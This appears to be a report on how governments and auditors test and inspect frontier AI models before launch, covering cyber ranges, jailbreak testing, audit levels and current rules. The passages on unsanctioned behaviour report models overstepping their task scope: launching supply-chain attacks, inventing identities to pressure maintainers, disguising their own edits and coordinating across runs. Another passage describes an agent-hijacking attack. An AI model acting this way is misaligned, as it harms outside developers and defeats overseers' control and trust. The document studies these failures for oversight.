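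Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, can check whether someone could restore an ability that the developer removed. UK AISI studied this in open-weight protein models, whose developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 it reported that this filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A tester who was not allowed to fine-tune could have missed that weakness. It matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model.

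Testers who hold the weights can run the model on their own computers, repeat a test without the developer watching, and study the model's internal activity. They can also confirm that two tests used the same model. But a government that stores a developer's weights has to protect them from theft, which gives both sides a reason to avoid this arrangement. If the weights are published, testers don't need the developer's agreement. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

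### Bringing out a model's abilities

Passing a test proves that the model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon. Ruling out those explanations is called elicitation. Testers try different prompts and connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working without human help. They also decide how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it can use on each.

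Testers usually set the computing budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its easier tasks, 50 million for the harder ones, and 100 million on a cyber range. The performance of the model, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, was still improving at the 100 million limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results.

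The token limit can decide whether a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). If the testers had stopped every run at 50 million, about half or more of its successes would probably have counted as failures. UK AISI has also found that raising token limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A report that a model could not do something therefore means little unless it also gives the token limit.

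Even with a large budget, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168, so an attacker with the same unrestricted version could afford far more than the 12 attempts UK AISI made.

### Cyber attack

UK AISI tests individual skills with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, called the flag.

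No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch later reported 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two scores for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so these scores don't establish which model is better.

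#### The 32-step attack

A real attack requires many skills in sequence. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

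Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Even a fairly low rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

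However, this calculation holds only if a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can shut the attacker out. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

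Failed tests need to be interpreted just as carefully. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range focused on the technology that controls industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the most advanced models can do. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. An inspector who approved the earlier checkpoint may therefore have tested a model less capable of attacks than the later one.

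#### Zero Energy

The designers of each earlier range planted a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range without a planted path. It is the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the systems in the research division.

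| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
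| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can spread through a well-protected network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

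Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a real company in some ways. Help Net Security reports, among other differences, that no human or AI team responded to the attack, that the testers had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and that software updates stopped before September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC said the results were not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

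### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers can't ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works, so they measure parts of the task. The quickest test is a large set of questions with known answers. Software can mark it, and experts can take it for comparison. In longer tasks, the model plans laboratory work or explains why an experiment failed, and specialists mark the answers.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that some models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the report also found that models were making more advanced laboratory skills accessible to laypeople. A model that scores well on a knowledge test can supply information that someone might otherwise need an expert for, but the score doesn't show that a beginner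 could follow the advice, get the materials and carry out the work.

An uplift study measures this more directly. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, then compare how well each group does a harmless version of the task. These studies need volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory, so they are hard to complete in the days or weeks before a launch. Pre-launch decisions about biology therefore rely on written tests.

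General-purpose models may also help people use specialist tools, such as models trained on biological data. Some developers restrict access to the most dangerous of these tools. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gives less protection, even if the general-purpose model has little biological knowledge.

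Outsiders have less information about tests for biological weapons than about tests for cyber attacks. Publishing a detailed task could help someone make a biological weapon, so testers have a good reason to keep the questions and answers private.

### Strength of safeguards

To test safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them, looking especially for universal jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reported that UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

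This kind of result measures how much effort an attack takes. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, though probably not a determined group. The effort required can also fall suddenly when someone finds a better method. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a technique became public, attackers would need much less skill than the original testers.

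Failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence too, since narrower ones may remain, as Amazon's researchers found with Claude Fable 5.

#### How CAISI tested an agent

CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It has also tested a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's team included specialists in cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents.

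The team found two conventional software vulnerabilities, and at first thought other protections in the product would stop an attacker from using them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

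A team that tested only the model's answers, or only the surrounding software, might have missed this attack. This account comes from the developer, and little is public about CAISI's current methods.

### Unsanctioned behaviour

Besides testing what a model can do and what a user can make it do, testers check for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that nobody requested. They give the model a legitimate job, set limits on what it may access or change, and watch whether it stays within them. The instructions need to be clear, because a model that crosses an unclear limit may have misunderstood its task.

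#### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulated environment before the model's public release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning it put malicious code into software that other people would use. The simulated software it attacked was outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

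Unclear instructions explain only part of this. UK AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate, much larger simulation. It received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The flagged cases included bypassing access controls and using a credential to read Slack messages. Astra looked more dangerous than Sol in the other simulation, but both results can be correct, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still be more likely to attempt one kind of attack.

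The 29.2% figure is useful for comparing the three OpenAI models under the same conditions and for deciding which safeguards Astra needs. It is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, since the cyber classifiers were off and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

#### The live-internet runs of July 2026

In July 2026, a UK AISI test affected real people. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks the models were allowed to attack and listed several systems as out of bounds.

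UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

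The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's decision could therefore lead to unsanctioned actions in several runs, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

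UK AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope. The testers also had not specifically told the models to avoid using the internet against people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

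Staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within an hour. UK AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders but means the results can't show whether the Astra models would have gone beyond the range with internet access.

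### What short tests and old tests miss

UK AISI had four days (96 hours) with GPT-6.2 Astra. The previous model's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so only two runs of that length would fit one after the other. Testers can run many copies at once, but then they can't use what they learn from one run to improve the next. They also have little time to correct a faulty set-up and start again.

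Testers also have to leave things out of a short test. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, though such help may be the more immediate danger if criminals work alongside a model. UK AISI expects that human guidance, better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the models' results.

More time would not fix a test that has become too easy. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with the same 95% interval as before, that its true success rate on this network is above about 74%. That result doesn't show how much harder a network would have to be before the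 model failed. A more capable successor could get the same perfect score, and a regulator relying on Zero Energy would see no difference between them.

In April, UK AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and it planned harder ones. By December, its hardest range had a similar problem. A regulator that wrote a particular test into law would have to replace it often, perhaps several times a year, and have the next test ready before models mastered the current one.

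Tests of behaviour have a different gap, because testers mostly build them around failures they already know about. Governments and private testers examined Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, before both were released on 9 June, but the live-internet attacks came to light seven weeks later. UK AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its simulation for GPT-6 Astra and found this valuable. But it calls finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

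## What records and company practices does an inspector examine?

A test shows how one version of a model behaved during the test. An inspector also needs to know how the developer trained the model, who can access its weights, what went wrong during development, and whether customers will get the same version that was tested. Most of this information is in the company's records or known to its employees, so an inspector also has to read files and interview people.

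### Why a good test result can mislead

Testers can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, so they have an interest in concluding that companies need more audits. But government testers have already run into some of these problems.

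A developer has many models at once, including saved versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An inspector who examines only the best-known model may miss a riskier one. The choice of version can also affect test results, as when UK AISI got higher scores from a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview than from an earlier one.

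The same weights can also behave differently under different settings, so the test result applies to the launched product only while its filters, tools and other settings match those used in the test.

A product can be unsafe even when each of its parts looks safe. CAISI successfully attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the model.

Finally, a company that protects its public service well can still protect its stored weights badly. Even with an excellent test of the company's filters, an inspector learns little about the danger from a thief who copies the weights.

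### The evidence, item by item

#### Model report

The model report is the developer's own description of the model and its risks, and it gives the inspector a set of claims to check. Signatories of the EU code's safety and security chapter send one to the AI Office. The code asks for much more than test scores:

- how the developer built the model, including its training method and data, and how it differs from the developer's earlier models;
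- which versions the developer will release or use, and how their safeguards and risks differ;
- the results of all evaluations relevant to systemic risk, how testers ran them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards and security measures, with their limitations;
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
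- how the developer decided to go ahead, and any available reports from independent outside evaluators.

The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave, according to GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents. Without a specification, a developer could tell an inspector that almost any surprising behaviour was intended.

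The five random samples help officials see what a test involved, but if a model misbehaved in 10% of runs, the samples would contain no example of it 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

A false model report could hide an untested version or a known weakness in a safeguard. To check the version, an inspector can compare cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from files) of the tested and launched weights. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same, but the filters and tools could still differ. Even an honest report can have gaps, because companies don't test for misuses they haven't thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

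#### Safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects the test results to the decision to launch. Without one, the inspector can't tell which results the decision depends on, and the company can change its reasons later. A safety case can be misleading even if every statement in it is true, because those statements may not support its conclusion.

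Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model with strong hacking skills. The table gives a short safety case, with invented figures.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling access online will not let unskilled people carry out cyberattacks that were beyond them before | The two supporting claims |
| Safeguards | Unskilled users cannot get useful attack help from the service | The filter blocked 99% of 2,000 attack requests; experts found no universal jailbreak in 300 hours |
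| Security | Nobody outside the company can get the model without its safeguards | Logs show that only 12 employees can reach the weights; hired hackers failed to copy them |

The inspector should question the 99% figure because it applies to single requests, while the claim is about a person who may keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

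The company might reply that it suspends an account after five blocked requests, which cuts the chance of success to about 5% per account. But an attacker who opens 20 accounts can still make all 100 attempts. The safety case therefore depends on a third, unstated claim that the company can tell when several accounts belong to the same person, and it contains no evidence for this. The inspector should ask for that evidence before spending more time on the filter.

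Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments of safeguards often examine a single system and overlook controls across accounts. Those controls matter because attackers can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Academic researchers have demonstrated this method, and investigators later found people using it.

#### Training and test logs

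An inspector can use logs to check whether the model report matches what happened. Training logs and records of computing use show what the developer trained and when. Test logs list every run, with the version, settings and token limit. Inspectors can also pick some of the company's evaluations and repeat them to see whether they get similar results.

If test logs are missing, an inspector may miss failed runs, or a token limit too low for the model to have a real chance of succeeding. Without training logs, the inspector may not find out that the model was trained on the test questions, or that the company trained another model and didn't declare it.

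Inspectors can look for undeclared models with compute accounting, in which they add up the work the company says its chips did and compare it with the work the chips could have done. A large unexplained gap may come from a hidden training run or from poor bookkeeping. The method is technically difficult, and at lower levels of scrutiny auditors mostly have to accept the company's figures without verifying them.

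#### Incident records

An incident record should state what happened, which model was involved, how staff found out and what they changed. Inspectors look for repeated problems, because a company that fixes each one separately may have missed a common cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. An inspector would want to know whether the same set-up mistake caused all four and whether the company fixed it before the next test.

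If a company leaves incidents out of its log, the inspector may treat a known behaviour as a remote possibility. Companies have some reason to leave them out, since disclosure can bring bad press. An inspector can partly check the log against government filings, though near misses may appear only in the log. Illinois' new AI safety law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

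#### Security controls

The inspector needs a list of the people and programs that can copy or change the model's weights, the logs of their access, and the results of break-in attempts by hired testers. The list should include those with access to copies held outside the company, because some developers send customised weights to a customer's data centre.

A false list could hide an easy way to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research-related intellectual property from at least two AI developers. Security audits are well established, and some developers already buy them, but they were designed for ordinary business systems. Outsiders have much less experience checking how well model weights are protected or whether someone has tampered with training data. A standard security certificate is therefore useful but incomplete evidence.

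#### Monitoring plan

A monitoring plan explains what the company will watch after launch, what will trigger a response, and who can restrict the model or switch it off. The inspector should check that those people have the technical access and authority to act at night and on weekends. A company could have a written plan and still not notice misuse until a victim complained.

The plan should also cover changes the company makes. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors could help detect changes by regularly sending the same prompts to the public service and looking for statistical differences in the answers. But experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review, and a company that decides this for itself can avoid review by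 classifying a large change as minor.

#### Staff interviews

Interviews show how people make decisions in practice, including pressures that the records may leave out. For example, the records may show that the safety team approved a launch on Monday, while an engineer remembers that executives had announced the date the week before and nobody felt able to object.

Interviews are less useful if the company picks the people or sends a manager to sit in. Inspectors should choose some of the interviewees themselves, including people who worked on tests that went badly. Employees also need a safe way to report concerns. The Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment that had explicitly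 examined an AI company's safety culture.

### Four levels of assurance

An inspector who spends a year inside the company can be more confident than one who spends three weeks asking a model questions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Access | Time | Confidence | What it can miss |
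|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Some confidence about one system, relying heavily on the company's word | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; incident records; interviews across departments | Months | Rests mainly on direct evidence; can catch negligence and selective reporting | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
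| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years | Conclusions very likely true; catches most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs of all computing; short-notice visits; several independent teams | Continuous | Holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

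An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that staff followed the release procedure.

The biggest practical difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A government that based approval on an AAL-1 audit would still be trusting the developer on many points.

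The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and AAL-4 was infeasible. UK AISI spent four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, much less time than even an AAL-1 audit would take, although its cyber tests were more demanding than many longer assessments would be.

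An AAL-2 audit takes months, but Executive Order 14409 gives the American government up to 30 days with a model. To finish the audit before launch, inspectors would have to start during training, much as the NRC inspected the Vogtle nuclear plant during its construction.

The cost of an audit matters less to developers than to a small agency. The paper's loose estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. At those prices, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year.

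### What the rules now demand

The EU code is the most detailed of the current rules on what a developer must document before launch. It also commits signatories to independent outside evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators.

#### Illinois

Illinois goes further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before a public launch, or without one.

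The audits start on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must each year hire an independent auditor with proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The California and New York laws on which Illinois modelled its Act do not require these audits.

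An annual audit differs from a pre-launch inspection because a company could launch a model the week after an audit and not be audited again for nearly a year. The auditor checks compliance with an Act that lets the company write its own safety framework, so an undemanding framework may make the audit easier to pass.

#### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

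1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
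4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

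The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The companies have committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

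The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use the time to read records and interview staff, and might improve the standards. But a company that writes its standards after hiring its auditor can fit those standards to its existing practices. The deadlines Reuters reported do not include a date for the first external audit report.

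### Who pays the auditor?

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. AI auditors also need access to the next model, which the developer can refuse. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a rubber stamp, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

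Some remedies leave the company as the client but limit its influence. Auditors can disclose their financial ties, refuse consulting work from companies they audit, and wait a set period before moving between an auditing firm and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for generous terms. Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results.

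In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of public companies. Congress created it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

These rules are harder to apply in a field with so few companies and experts. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that works only for frontier developers might have just four or five clients, so at least one would have to provide more than 15% of its fees. Many qualified people also own shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Under one proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them.

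Changing who pays would address the conflict more directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Regulators could pay from a fund, or an industry body could collect a levy from all developers. The paper does not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. It says that auditors at AAL-3 must be paid by someone other than the company they audit, and it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the accord's six signatories to hire their auditors.

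A levy would achieve little if each company could still choose its auditor, because the auditor would have to please the company to get the work. A regulator or an independent body would need to assign auditors as well as pay them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as additional assessors for the tests under Executive Order 14409. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

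However, they depend on the government. Anthropic might reasonably doubt the neutrality of assessors chosen by the Defense Department, which declared it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Letting a developer appeal to a body outside that department would reduce this problem, but it would delay launch.

None of these payment schemes would immediately produce more auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. If every developer asked for an audit at the highest levels, there would not be enough people to do the work.

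## How is the limit that decides approval set?

Someone has to decide which inspection results should stop a launch. Most of the limits that governments and companies now use for AI only determine which duties or safeguards apply to a model, and the developer then decides whether to launch it. China has published the closest thing to a pass mark, and it mostly concerns what a chatbot says.

A safety limit can apply to five different things:

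- the amount of computing that went into training the model;
- the model's measured capability, such as whether it can break into a network;
- its score on a fixed test;
- the safeguards around it;
- its estimated risk, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

### Training compute

Lawmakers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model, a common estimate is

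C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also counts later fine-tuning. A model whose initial training falls between the two thresholds would face the EU's stricter duties but would probably fall outside the Californian law. New York's RAISE Act uses the Californian figure. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

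Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell months ahead whether a rule will apply. Inspectors can check the figure against chip records. But compute is only loosely related to danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also pass on much of a large model's ability with little compute by training a small model on its answers. A specialised biology model could be dangerous at a small fraction of either limit. The EU allows for mistakes in both directions by letting a developer argue that its model has no systemic risk, and letting the Commission designate a model below the limit as having systemic risk.

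Compute therefore works better as a screen for deciding which models need testing than as a limit on launch. A harmless model above the screening level would only have to be tested, whereas a launch limit at the same level would keep it off the market and still let a small, dangerous model through.

### Measured capability

Companies mostly set their own limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy METR studied for its 2024 edition used capability thresholds. These typically concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy itself without human assistance, or automate AI research.

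The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. OpenAI can still launch a model at either level, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating.

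Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it would significantly help a team with expert support to do the same with novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes. The two thresholds call for different safeguards, because a filter that can catch an amateur asking for a recipe may miss an expert whose narrow questions look like ordinary research.

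A capability threshold relates more directly to the danger than a compute threshold does, but it depends on words such as "significantly" and "well-defended", which the company both writes and interprets. No single test score can determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. UK AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but another reader could decide that tests on a network without defenders can't show what would happen on a hardened one.

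Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk. They often leave out who is likely to attack and how well the targets can protect themselves. A model with strong hacking skills does more damage before hospitals fix a serious flaw than after, though its capability is the same. Capability thresholds also fit poorly with harms that task performance doesn't measure, such as violations of fundamental rights.

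### China's pass marks

China's pass marks come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration of China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content, such as defaming someone or inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out such content, updates it at least monthly, and tests the model on a random sample. The developer also writes two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

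| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, as judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, as judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test exists because a model that refused everything could pass the other three. The model must answer questions on topics including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. Western developers also struggle with over-blocking, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5.

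This standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is formally optional, and a vendor's listing classes it as "Recommended". But companies have a strong reason to meet it because it supports the filing they need before launch, as did the earlier rules in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

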